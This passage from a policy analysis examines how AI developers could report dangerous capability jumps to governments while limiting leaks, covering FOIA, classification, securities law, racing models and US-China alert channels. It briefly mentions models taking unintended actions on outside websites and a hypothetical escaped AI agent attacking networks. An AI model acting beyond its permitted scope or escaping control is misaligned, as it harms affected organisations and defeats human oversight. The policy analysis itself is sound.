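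The hacking-tool controls also show how easily an entry can restrict people it was not meant to restrict. When BIS first proposed them in 2015, it received almost 300 comments, many from security researchers who feared that they would need a licence to tell a foreign colleague about a software flaw. BIS renegotiated the wording with its international partners and did not issue a working rule until October 2021, with exemptions for sharing information about flaws and responding to attacks. A list of AI capabilities would need such exemptions from the start, since early notice is meant to let defenders make repairs.

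Competitors can also learn from a published list what a government thinks is worth protecting. China's draft would prohibit exports of some technology for perovskite solar cells, a newer design in which Chinese companies lead, but would only restrict exports of technology for heterojunction cells. A foreign manufacturer could reasonably guess from this that China values the perovskite technology more.

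For AI, the damage would depend on what the entry revealed. Governments are widely known to worry about cyberattacks and biological weapons, so naming them would reveal little. An entry for a particular training method would be much worse, because it would tell every rival that the method works. A precise threshold could also be revealing if officials had set it just above what published models can do. If BIS added an entry a few weeks after a developer's confidential report, outsiders could infer that someone had reached the capability it covered, and perhaps who.

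BIS could reduce this risk by publishing only broad headings, such as "automated attacks on fully patched systems", and giving frontier developers the exact tests and scores in a confidential annex. Because these developers compete, officials should set each score before any company is known to have reached it, and revise the scores on fixed dates instead of after a surprising advance. A developer that read the annex would then learn which capabilities worried officials, but not whether a rival had achieved them. The list should leave out research methods, because a general duty to report important discoveries would reveal less about them, although it leaves more to the company's judgement.

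## How a report could leak and what protects it

Suppose a researcher discovers that an unreleased model can break into fully patched servers. The testing team reproduces the result, and executives and lawyers decide how to report it. A small government office reads the report and passes it to other agencies. Under H.R. 9477, the Commerce Department would also inform ten members of Congress, each of whom would probably consult an aide. Officials might then warn the companies that need to fix their software.

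If each of *n* readers independently leaks with probability *p*, the chance that nobody leaks is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. In the table, *p* is 1 per cent, and the numbers of readers are invented but plausible.

| Who learns of the finding | New readers | Total | Chance of a leak so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers and their managers | 10 | 10 | 10% |
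| Executives and lawyers | 10 | 20 | 18% |
| Receiving office | 5 | 25 | 22% |
| Other agencies | 25 | 50 | 39% |
| Members of Congress and aides | 20 | 70 | 51% |
| Companies that need to make repairs | 30 | 100 | 63% |

The receiving office adds only four percentage points to the risk of a leak. Most of the risk comes from sharing the report afterwards, but sharing is also what makes the report useful.

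The risk of a leak also grows with time. If each reader had a 1 per cent chance of leaking every month, ten readers would have a 45 per cent chance of a leak over six months. A secret that only has to last until a software patch is ready is much easier to keep than one with no end date.

### Where the exposure comes from

Employees who never test a model can also leak a finding. Nolan reported that the draft announcement of Claude Mythos was in Anthropic's publishing system, which made uploaded files public unless a user changed the setting. If a developer guards its test results but not its draft blog posts, the document that explains the finding most clearly is unprotected.

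The next weak point is transmission. A company in a hurry may send the report to the wrong place, as OpenAI did when it emailed the Australian government's public inbox. Ordinary email is risky even when the report goes to the right inbox. Hackers read confidential information about banks by breaking into email at the OCC, a US bank regulator. A dedicated encrypted system would avoid both problems, provided officials didn't then copy the report into their email.

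Briefings are harder to control. Treasury Secretary Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Powell met the heads of large banks about Mythos on Tuesday, 7 April 2026. By Thursday two people had told reporters about the meeting, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). By Friday Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) had named five of the chief executives invited and one who could not come. Anthropic had announced the model by then, so the people who talked may have seen little harm in it and might have been more careful with a real secret. Even so, it is discouraging that details of the meeting became public within three days.

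Lawsuits can expose a report long after the emergency. Hoefer points out that a candid report may describe what engineers knew and when, which would make it valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor. If a court orders the company to produce the report, the other side's lawyers and experts can read it. Moran's bill in the House of Representatives would keep the report out of lawsuits, along with any material the company created solely to prepare it. The bill would not protect ordinary test logs, because the company would have made those anyway, so a plaintiff could still learn much of the finding without seeing the report.

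### Why leaks are not independent

The formula treats readers as if each made a separate decision, but they share computer systems and often have the same reasons to talk.

Suppose a hacker also has a 5 per cent chance of breaking into the system holding the report. With ten readers, the total risk is 1 − 0.95 × 0.99^10, or about 14 per cent. Cutting the readers to five reduces it to about 10 per cent, but no further cut can bring it below 5 per cent. At these rates, five readers add about as much risk as the system does, so an office that small would gain more from better security than from excluding one more official.

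Readers also share motives for leaking. Suppose nine reports in ten are dull and nobody leaks them, while the tenth is so contentious that each reader has a 10 per cent chance of leaking it. The average risk per reader is still 1 per cent. But with a hundred readers, the chance that a given report leaks is about 10 per cent, because the contentious report is almost certain to leak and the others never do. If every report carried the same 1 per cent risk per reader, that chance would be 63 per cent. With ten readers, the contentious report would still have a 65 per cent chance of leaking.

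This suggests limiting access to a report based not only on how dangerous its contents are but also on how much people will want to talk about it. In April 2026 Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court over being designated a supply-chain risk. Officials on either side of that dispute could have had a reason to leak a report about Anthropic's new model, even if the report contained little that a hacker could use.

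### Spies

A spy could steal a report without any reader disclosing it. In January 2026 a jury convicted Leon Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade-secret theft. Feith testified to the House Intelligence Committee, in *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, that Ding took over 2,000 pages of Google's confidential AI material while secretly setting up a company in China.

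David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, identifies three threats to frontier developers: hacking, disloyal insiders and distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. The White House said in April that foreign groups, mainly in China, were distilling American models through tens of thousands of proxy accounts. Distillation requires querying the model, so it is of little use against one that only the developer's staff can access. To learn about an unreleased model, a foreign intelligence service would need an insider, a hack or a copy of a report about it. A government office that held such reports from every developer would be an attractive target, because one intrusion could reveal all their findings.

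Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) describes similar warnings at a July hearing. Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official, said China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at frontier model companies. The White House had told national security agencies to help protect advanced AI, but had not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one for quantum research.

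Much of this evidence is testimony from former officials who want more counterintelligence, and it does not show how often spies succeed. The Ding conviction is firmer evidence, but it concerns one insider whom the authorities caught, and nobody outside the intelligence services can estimate how many they missed.

Feith also complains that Washington has no systematic way to notice when a company becomes strategically important, and often finds out through a defence contract or after an intrusion. A capability report could help, because the receiving office could tell counterintelligence officials which company had made a discovery without saying what it was. Those officials could then help protect the company before foreign spies learned of the discovery.

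### Public-records requests

An AI developer's main existing protection under the Freedom of Information Act is Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and privileged or confidential "commercial or financial information" that an agency obtained from a person.

For decades, courts let the government withhold a company's information if releasing it would substantially harm the company's competitive position or make it harder for the government to get such information in future. From 1992 the influential D.C. Circuit kept this test for information companies had to submit, but used an easier one for voluntary submissions, protecting anything the company did not customarily make public.

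The Supreme Court abandoned the harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the government how much each shop received in food-stamp payments. A trial judge found the shops' predictions of competitive harm too speculative and ordered the government to release the figures. The Supreme Court reversed the decision, holding that "confidential" has its ordinary meaning of private or secret. Information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

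The Court did not decide whether the assurance is always necessary. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* advises agencies to consider it anyway, and says it can be express or implied. An agency can give an express assurance in a regulation, a letter or a notice on its website. An office that receives AI reports could settle the question with one sentence on its submission page. But a notice that the agency intends to publish the reports would normally end the protection.

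An unreleased model's test results should meet this standard, but there are gaps:

- Developers routinely publish test results when they release a model. A journalist could argue that they do not customarily keep this kind of information private, and the argument would get stronger after the release.
- The exemption covers information obtained from a person, so it may not protect the results of the government's own tests, except where they would reveal what the company supplied.
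- Since 2016 agencies have generally had to foresee some harm from disclosure before they withhold a record. A developer would be wise to explain the harm in its report.
- A refusal to release a report can confirm that it exists. To avoid this, an agency would have to refuse to confirm or deny having one, and do so even when it had none.

Sharing a finding with a few outsiders probably wouldn't forfeit the protection. The department relies on an earlier Supreme Court case about FBI sources, in which the Court said people can speak in confidence even if they know a limited number of others will hear.

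Court delays also help the developer. The *Argus Leader* dispute was in court from at least 2012 until 2019. A downloadable model could attack Firefox within nine months of Mythos Preview's tests, so a lawsuit over an AI report might well continue after the information in it is no longer secret.

Congress could remove most of the uncertainty by passing a statutory exemption, such as the one in Moran's bill. An agency could then withhold a report without examining how the company treats each fact in it. But the public would lose a way to find out whether officials ignored a warning. A yearly account of how quickly the office handled its reports, published well after the event, would partly make up for that loss.

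An exemption only governs what an agency releases on request. Other laws cover officials who leak. Under the Trade Secrets Act, for example, a federal employee who discloses a company's secrets without authority can go to prison for up to a year.

### Classification

Classification is the strongest legal protection. Officials mark information confidential, secret or top secret according to how much damage its release could do to national security. People need a clearance and a reason to see it, and must use approved rooms and networks. Anyone who leaks it can be sentenced to years in prison.

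President Obama's 2009 order on classification covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. Officials could therefore classify their own analysis of a capability jump, and perhaps their copy of the report, but this would not normally make the developer's test logs classified. The company could still discuss those logs with uncleared staff over ordinary networks. Officials would need the company's agreement or another law to control the logs themselves.

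The bigger drawback of classification is that it keeps out people who could help. Background checks can take months, and non-citizens generally cannot hold a clearance. The researcher who made the discovery might be unable to read the government's assessment of it and point out a mistake. To warn the volunteers who maintain a vulnerable piece of free software, officials would first have to write an unclassified version of the warning and get it approved.

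It makes more sense to classify only the parts of a report that need it. Intelligence about who is trying to steal the model warrants classification, as does an exploit that works against military systems. A statement that the model is unusually good at hacking probably does not, because defenders need that information quickly and keeping it secret would soon serve little purpose.

### Sending less

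A developer can also protect a finding by limiting what each reader gets. Suppose a hundred people learn that a model has an unusual skill, ten see the test results and three see the training method. If each person has a 1 per cent chance of leaking what they know, the chance of a leak is about 63 per cent for the skill's existence, 10 per cent for the results and 3 per cent for the method. The receiving office may not need the method, because it can judge the danger from the task, the success rate, the amount of human help and the cost of each attempt.

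Anthropic divided information in this way after its models took unintended actions on outside websites. According to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the company briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved. Its public account left out the organisations' names and some details, partly to avoid exposing flaws in their systems. By 3 November, less than four weeks later, Hoefer could identify the State Department and the Philadelphia police, both of which had commented publicly on their cases. A company's redactions therefore work only while everyone else who knows the facts stays quiet.

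Officials who need more detail could read it in a secure room, without phones, or on the developer's premises. They would still remember what they read, but they could not reproduce a thousand lines of exploit code. This arrangement suits a few specialists but would be a poor way to warn thirty companies by the end of the week.

Access logs record who opened a report and when. The office could also give each reader a slightly different wording, so that a quotation in the press could be traced to one reader's copy. Both measures deter people who fear being caught. A hacker with a stolen password would look like an authorised reader, so the system should also raise an alarm when one account opens far more reports than its owner needs. Such an alarm might have limited the FinCEN leak.

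Each developer could also keep a small group of cleared staff to receive classified warnings and answer officials' questions. Feith wants the government to help companies vet employees. That could catch a recruit with undisclosed foreign ties, but it could easily turn into suspicion of anyone born in China. At a June hearing covered in *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026), John Yang of Asian Americans Advancing Justice, a civil rights group, asked Congress to use "a scalpel, not a sledgehammer". Developers have a practical reason to agree, since they depend on researchers from abroad. Monitoring everyone with access to the weights for unusual behaviour would be fairer than screening by ancestry, and would also cover American-born insiders.

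### What silence gives away

In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving as an air force lieutenant, searched Western journals for responses to his discovery with Konstantin Petrzhak, two years earlier, that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously. He found none, and he saw that the leading American and British physicists had almost stopped publishing on fission. American scientists had agreed to withhold such papers to avoid helping Germany. Flyorov guessed that they were working on a bomb. In April he wrote to Stalin about the silence and urged him to build a uranium bomb "without delay".

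The Soviet Union started its project later that year. Flyorov's letter was probably not decisive, because Soviet spies had already reported on British bomb research, but he had reached the right conclusion using only a library.

A halt in releases reveals less about a dangerous capability jump if the developer often halts releases for other reasons. Suppose a developer has a 5 per cent chance of a jump in any quarter, and halts releases in 80 per cent of quarters with a jump and 2 per cent of quarters without one. An outsider who sees a halt should put the chance of a jump at 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.019), or 68 per cent. If the developer instead halts releases in 20 per cent of quarters without a jump, that chance falls to 17 per cent.

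Companies now hold back models for several ordinary reasons. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic took two models offline in June after the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using them. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Anthropic had no plans to release a model it called Model 2, which its staff used heavily and which it described as one of many exploratory versions. A rival that saw only that a product was missing could not easily tell which reason applied. But the companies explained all three decisions, so an unexplained halt would stand out.

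Regular publications create the same problem. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and the August *Risk Report* (2026) includes notes on unreleased models and on what the company redacts. If the next edition dropped the notes on unreleased models, readers would wonder why. A developer could avoid this by deciding in advance which subjects it will always redact, even when it has nothing to hide.

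An urgent official briefing may reveal even more than a halt, because outsiders can guess the subject from the guest list. The bankers at the April briefing all ran banks that regulators consider important to the whole financial system. Some of Bloomberg's sources said Powell's presence showed the concern was systemic, not part of the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. Canada's central bank and major lenders held their own meeting that Friday. An observer who knew nothing of Mythos could have guessed from these meetings that banks faced some urgent threat.

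Many of the executives were already in Washington for a trade-group meeting. Officials could hold a closed security briefing every time bank chiefs gather, usually on routine matters, so that an urgent warning would need no special invitation. But some emergencies will require a warning before the next gathering, and a regular schedule cannot hide an order to switch off a model people are already using.

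### Investors and securities law

Capability news can move the shares of companies that had no part in the discovery. The day after the Mythos leak, shares in four cybersecurity companies fell, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks by 5 per cent and Okta and Zscaler by 6 per cent (Kumaresan, 2026, *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble*). Software shares fell again two days after the April announcement (Reuters, 2026, *US software stocks fall as Anthropic’s new AI model revives disruption fears*).

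Anyone who had known about Mythos in February could therefore have profited by betting against those shares, even though Anthropic's own shares were not publicly traded. Such trading may well be illegal. In 2024 a federal jury found Matthew Panuwat, a drug-company executive, liable for insider trading after he used confidential news about his employer to buy options in another firm. The STOCK Act of 2012 also bars members of Congress and federal employees from profiting from non-public information they learn at work. A capability office should forbid its staff to trade in any company a report might affect, because a burst of well-timed trades could reveal the secret.

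A company's own disclosure duties depend partly on whether a fact is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. US courts judge uncertain events by weighing their likelihood against the size of their effect. A small gain in a hacking test might not be material, but a model that customers would pay far more to use probably would be. Nolan (2026) reported early estimates that Anthropic could charge about five times as much for Mythos as for Opus.

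Even so, US law does not make a listed company publish every material fact as soon as it learns it. The company must file regular reports, announce specified events and avoid misleading investors. A surprising test result is not one of the specified events, so the developer can usually say nothing for a while, as long as it does not tell investors that its next model is on trend when it knows otherwise. It could also mislead investors by describing a danger as merely possible after its own tests have found it. EU and UK rules are stricter. They generally require prompt publication of price-sensitive news, though a company may delay if it has a legitimate reason, can keep the news secret and does not mislead the public.

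A company can generally report privately to government without breaking these rules. Regulation FD stops listed companies from giving material news to selected investors and market professionals before everyone else, but it does not normally apply to reports to an agency. The regulation matters more when a company warns defenders directly. JPMorgan Chase, for example, was an early member of Project Glasswing and also trades shares, so a listed developer would need the bank to agree to keep the finding confidential.

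The conflict is sharpest when a developer is selling its own shares. Anthropic sent the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) a confidential draft of its share-sale filing on 1 June and announced this the same day (Anthropic, 2026). In its public filing on 26 October, it warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A company is liable to investors if omitted facts make such a filing misleading.

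Suppose Anthropic discovered a jump in AI research automation after filing to go public but before selling the shares. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as saying that AI that improves AI is the core of the business plan, and that the company will lose to its rivals without it. After telling investors that, Anthropic could hardly argue that a breakthrough in the same field was unimportant. It would probably have to update the filing or postpone the sale, and a sudden postponement would prompt questions. A listed company would face a smaller version of this problem whenever it bought back shares or let staff who knew of such a breakthrough sell theirs.

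The Attorney General can already postpone a listed company's four-day deadline for disclosing a material cyberattack, initially for up to 30 days, by finding that disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety. The SEC could write a similar rule for capability jumps. The rule should require the company to stop trading in its own shares during the delay, because investors could otherwise be trading with a company that knew far more than they did.

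## Whether private reports would speed up or slow down a race

A report can set off a race even if it never leaks, because the officials who read it may press the company to go faster. There are four routes from a report to faster racing:

- A rival company learns of the capability jump and skimps on safety to catch up.
- The home government urges the leading company on.
- A foreign government learns of the jump, or guesses from a sudden silence, and pushes its own developers.
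- The reporting company speeds up because it fears losing its lead, either through a leak or through restrictions that apply only to it.

Better secrecy would narrow the routes through rival companies and foreign governments, but would do little about the other two.

The atomic bomb is the best-known case of a government pushing its own side to move faster. American officials backed the Manhattan Project partly because they did not know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein, who had warned President Roosevelt about a German bomb in 1939, told *Newsweek* in 1947 that if he had known Germany would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials could similarly come to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind a rival.

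But officials can also react to a report by restraining the company, as the US government did when it forced two Anthropic models offline in June 2026. The company's own reaction is harder to predict. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview after discovering its hacking skill, but another developer might have rushed to release it.

### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the standard model of how knowledge affects a race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability *c* is a random number between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

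Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, the losers get 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. When *µ* is large, skill mostly decides the race, because a team can gain at most one point by dropping its precautions.

Take two teams, with *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1. The model has three information conditions:

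- **No information.** Neither team knows even its own capability. If a team lowers its safety slightly, by *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and each extra win is worth *se*. But it also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the half of races it would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(2*e*), which is 1 here. Both teams take full precautions, and the risk of disaster is zero.
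- **Private information.** Each team knows its own capability but not its rival's. Its best choice is *s* = *c*/(*e* + 1), or *c*/2. The stronger team wins, and its capability averages 4/3, so average safety is 2/3 and the risk of disaster is 33 per cent.
- **Public information.** Both teams know both capabilities. The leader sets its safety at the gap between them divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. Averaged over all possible gaps, the risk is 42 per cent.

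Knowing a rival's capability can raise or lower the risk. For example, a leader with a capability of 1.6 that knows nothing about its rival sets its safety at 0.8, and the risk is 20 per cent. If both teams learn that the rival has 1.2, the rival drops all its precautions and scores 1.2. The leader must then cut its safety to 0.4 to win, and the risk rises to 60 per cent. If they learn instead that the rival has only 0.4, the leader can take full precautions and still win, so the risk falls to zero. Public knowledge therefore raises the risk in close races and lowers it in lopsided ones, and with these settings the increase outweighs the decrease on average.

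Other settings give different answers, as Armstrong and colleagues' formulas show.

| Teams | *µ* | Enmity | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the third row, where the teams are less hostile and skill matters less, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. In the last row, the number of teams matters far more than what they know. The real industry has perhaps half a dozen frontier developers, so it resembles the last row more than the first. Keeping reports secret from competitors may therefore reduce the danger less than the two-team case suggests.

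### If only one side finds out

If a report leaked, one team would learn the other's capability without the other knowing. Armstrong and colleagues do not analyse this case, but their rules can still be used to work out the outcome if the unaware team carries on as before.

In the close race above, the leader with 1.6 sets its safety at 0.8 and so scores 0.8. A rival with 1.2 that knows this can win by setting its own safety just below 0.4, which carries a 60 per cent risk of disaster. If only the leader knows its rival's position, it can see that the rival will score just 0.6, so it can take almost complete precautions and still win.

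With *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, the average risk over all pairs is 50 per cent if only the weaker team learns about the other, 17 per cent if only the stronger team does, 33 per cent if neither does, and 42 per cent if both teams are told everything. In this model, a secret leak to a weaker competitor is therefore more dangerous than telling both teams everything. A leader that expects such leaks would probably cut its safety in advance, which is the fourth route to faster racing.

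An office that received reports from every developer would know the gaps between them, and could in principle tell the leading developer that it had room to slow down. But the office could not do this only when the gap was wide, because a leading developer that heard nothing would then conclude that another developer was close behind.

### When luck decides the race

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score always wins. The later model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, adds luck. Two states compete, and each has a performance level *k* equal to its capability minus its safety. The chance that state 1 wins is

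1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))),

where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.72, and *m* is "decisiveness", meaning how reliably a small lead brings victory. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, 77 per cent if *m* is 6 and 88 per cent if *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the leader always wins and the model turns into a two-team version of Armstrong's.

In a simulation with *µ* at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below about 6, and more dangerous above that. When luck plays a large part, cutting corners gains a state little, so even close rivals have less reason to do it. Public knowledge also stops a hopelessly weak state from gambling because it thinks it might be close. As decisiveness rises, the danger from close rivals outweighs this benefit. The difference can be small, though, and for a race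 without luck, Armstrong's formulas give a risk of about 49 per cent at these settings whether capabilities are private or public.

Together, the models suggest that revealing capabilities raises the risk when rivals are close, hostile and confident that a small lead is enough to win. It lowers the risk when everyone can see that one side is far ahead, or when success still depends heavily on luck.

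A wide gap between rivals may be unsafe if they are hostile enough. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of when states deploy technologies before learning to make them safe, finds that a weak laggard normally holds back unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite related work in which a wider gap raises the risk when hostility is high. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also suggests that the laggard is a source of danger. So a report that one company had pulled far ahead would not necessarily calm the others.

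Besides the role of luck, the models differ in the number of competitors. Armstrong and colleagues allow any number of teams, while Emery-Xu and colleagues allow only two states. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also try a version in which the loser can cause one too, and find that this raises the risk under every information condition. That version fits AI better, because a developer in second place still trains and uses powerful AI systems.

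Both models fix each side's capability before the race begins, so in these models a leak can change how much risk a rival takes but not how capable it is. A leaked training method would make the rival more capable and narrow the gap. The models also measure how much safety the competitors give up, not how quickly the technology arrives. They support hiding a method more strongly than hiding the fact that a jump has occurred.

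How decisive the AI race is is hard to judge, but Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest looking at how certain the competitors are about the way ahead. In 1939–40, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists still published their results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk enough for the US to forecast how long a bomb would take, and secrecy and spending rose. AI developers now say they are close to automating their own research, which suggests they think a lead could soon become decisive. A capability jump could strengthen that belief by showing that a particular approach works.

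### The missile gap

Ignorance of a rival's capabilities can also cause a race. In the late 1950s, many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief in 1957 by boasting that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages".

The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of ICBMs as early as 1959, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. In August 1958 the intelligence agencies jointly estimated that it could have 100 in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. By September 1961, after satellites had begun photographing Soviet bases, the agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. In 1961 the Soviet Union actually had four missiles and the United States had 40.

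Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that a credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented a dangerous arms build-up. The Soviet boast instead frightened the Americans without giving them anything to check. An AI company that hints at a secret breakthrough could alarm its competitors in a similar way.

The US learned in 1961 that it was ahead of the Soviet Union, yet it had more than 1,000 ICBMs by 1965. By then, budgets, contracts and new military plans gave the programme support that did not depend on the original estimate. The Manhattan Project also continued after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. In both cases, better information arrived too late to stop a race that had started without it, which is an argument for reporting before governments and companies commit themselves to one.

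Secret intelligence did not calm the public, either. American U-2 spy planes had flown over the Soviet Union since 1956 without finding a large missile force, and President Eisenhower doubted that the missile gap was real. But he would not reveal the flights to support his view, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. Officials who knew from confidential reports that a rumoured AI breakthrough was false would have the same difficulty reassuring the public, unless they could publish a summary that outsiders trusted.

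Disclosure also had risks. In October 1961 the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, publicly described how far ahead the US was. Some historians think this helped persuade Khrushchev to put shorter-range missiles in Cuba the following year, to quickly narrow a gap that was now public. That would fit the models in which a hostile laggard takes more risk when the gap is wide.

Emery-Xu and colleagues contrast the missile gap with a case in which secrecy appears to have helped. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a regional race. By contrast, the Soviet Union publicly revealed its capability when it launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, and the US launched its own satellite four months later. These cases illustrate the model but are weak tests of it, because South Africa's neighbours had little prospect of building a bomb whatever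 they knew, and the US had a satellite programme before Sputnik.

### Telling allies

Reporting only to the home government limits how many people see the report, but allied countries run much of the same software. If an American model can break into fully patched servers, British hospitals and Japanese power companies need software fixes as much as American ones do. But allies also have AI companies that compete with the one reporting, so a notice that helps an allied government defend itself could also help those companies if it reached them.

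The history of the atomic bomb shows the risks of both sharing secrets and refusing to share them. Britain sent scientists to Los Alamos, the main laboratory of the American bomb project, and one of them, Klaus Fuchs, spied for the Soviet Union. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that Soviet spying sped up the Soviet bomb by a year or two. But in 1946 Congress cut Britain off from American atomic secrets, and within months the British government decided to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952.

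For AI, the sensible course is to tell allies what needs repair and roughly how soon, without revealing the training method. The home government could agree with them in advance on who receives the warning and who may read it. An ally that trusts the arrangement has less reason to rush its own developers to find out what the Americans can do.

### Telling a rival state

On 24 July 1945 President Truman told Joseph Stalin that the US had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Stalin showed little surprise, because his spies had already told him about the project. According to the memoirs of Marshal Georgy Zhukov, who was there, Stalin said that evening that the Soviet scientists should speed up their work. Truman had disclosed enough to confirm that the bomb worked, without offering any agreement.

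A government could offer something in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. The pact can be self-enforcing if each side gains more by keeping it than by breaking it, but when the rewards of being first are high, it works only for some sizes of gap between leader and laggard. An American government that knew of a capability jump would know better what it could safely offer, although China would try to work out why the offer had come.

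The best precedent for warning a rival is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments adopted in September 1986. The Chernobyl reactor had exploded on 26 April that year, and the Soviet Union announced it two days later, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Under the convention, if an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and could significantly affect another country, the country responsible must notify those at risk "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and then supply information that helps others limit the harm. Each country names a contact point available at all hours, and can provide some information in confidence.

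Cold War enemies could accept these terms because a warning revealed little about how to build a better reactor, and everyone near a cloud of fallout wanted to know about it. But the convention applies to incidents and does not require a country to report a dangerous finding. In 1983, engineers testing a reactor at Ignalina, in Soviet Lithuania, found that inserting the control rods could briefly increase its power. Chernobyl's reactors had the same flaw, which contributed to the explosion three years later. The convention would not have required the Soviet Union to report the Ignalina finding.

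The new arrangement between the US and China has the same limit. After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical statements from both governments, though the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) also reports that the next talks were due by November.

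In October the US and China were discussing whether to make AI cooperation one of the outcomes of their presidents' next meeting, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). They also planned to share good practice on testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent wants a channel that lets each government quickly alert the other if something goes seriously wrong with one of its own models. But by 17 November neither government had publicly explained what would count as serious, who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, EconoTimes reported.

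Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before they face an emergency. Routine use would also make the channel more informative and less alarming, since an official whose first message arrives during a crisis may suspect a trick. The exchange on testing could provide this contact and might help the two sides agree on how to describe a dangerous result.

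The US could use the channel to warn China about an escaped AI agent that was attacking Chinese networks. China would see the attack anyway, and the warning would help it tell an accident from an act of war. Reporting a new hacking skill found in a contained test would be riskier, because China would learn that the skill was possible and its own hackers could act before American companies finished fixing the flaws the model had found. The US could reasonably wait until those repairs were well advanced and then share the list of flaws without describing how the model had found them.

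### Antitrust law and talking to competitors

Companies that tell each other about capability jumps also run a legal risk. US antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to unreasonable restraints of trade, and a court can treat an exchange of sensitive plans as evidence of an agreement. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make the subscriptions less valuable.

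The alleged agreement took place largely in public, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate on slowing down, and the leaders of the other three companies responded in agreement the same day. Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the suit traces the coordination back to a July statement signed by employees of several AI companies.

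These are allegations, and public support for an idea falls well short of a binding agreement. The plaintiffs do not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Privately reporting one's own test result to the government is even further from an agreement, because the developer makes no promise to a competitor and learns nothing about one.

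US courts also generally protect companies from antitrust liability for petitioning the government, even when they do it together. A report required by statute would carry even less antitrust risk, because the company would be obeying the law rather than coordinating with other companies.

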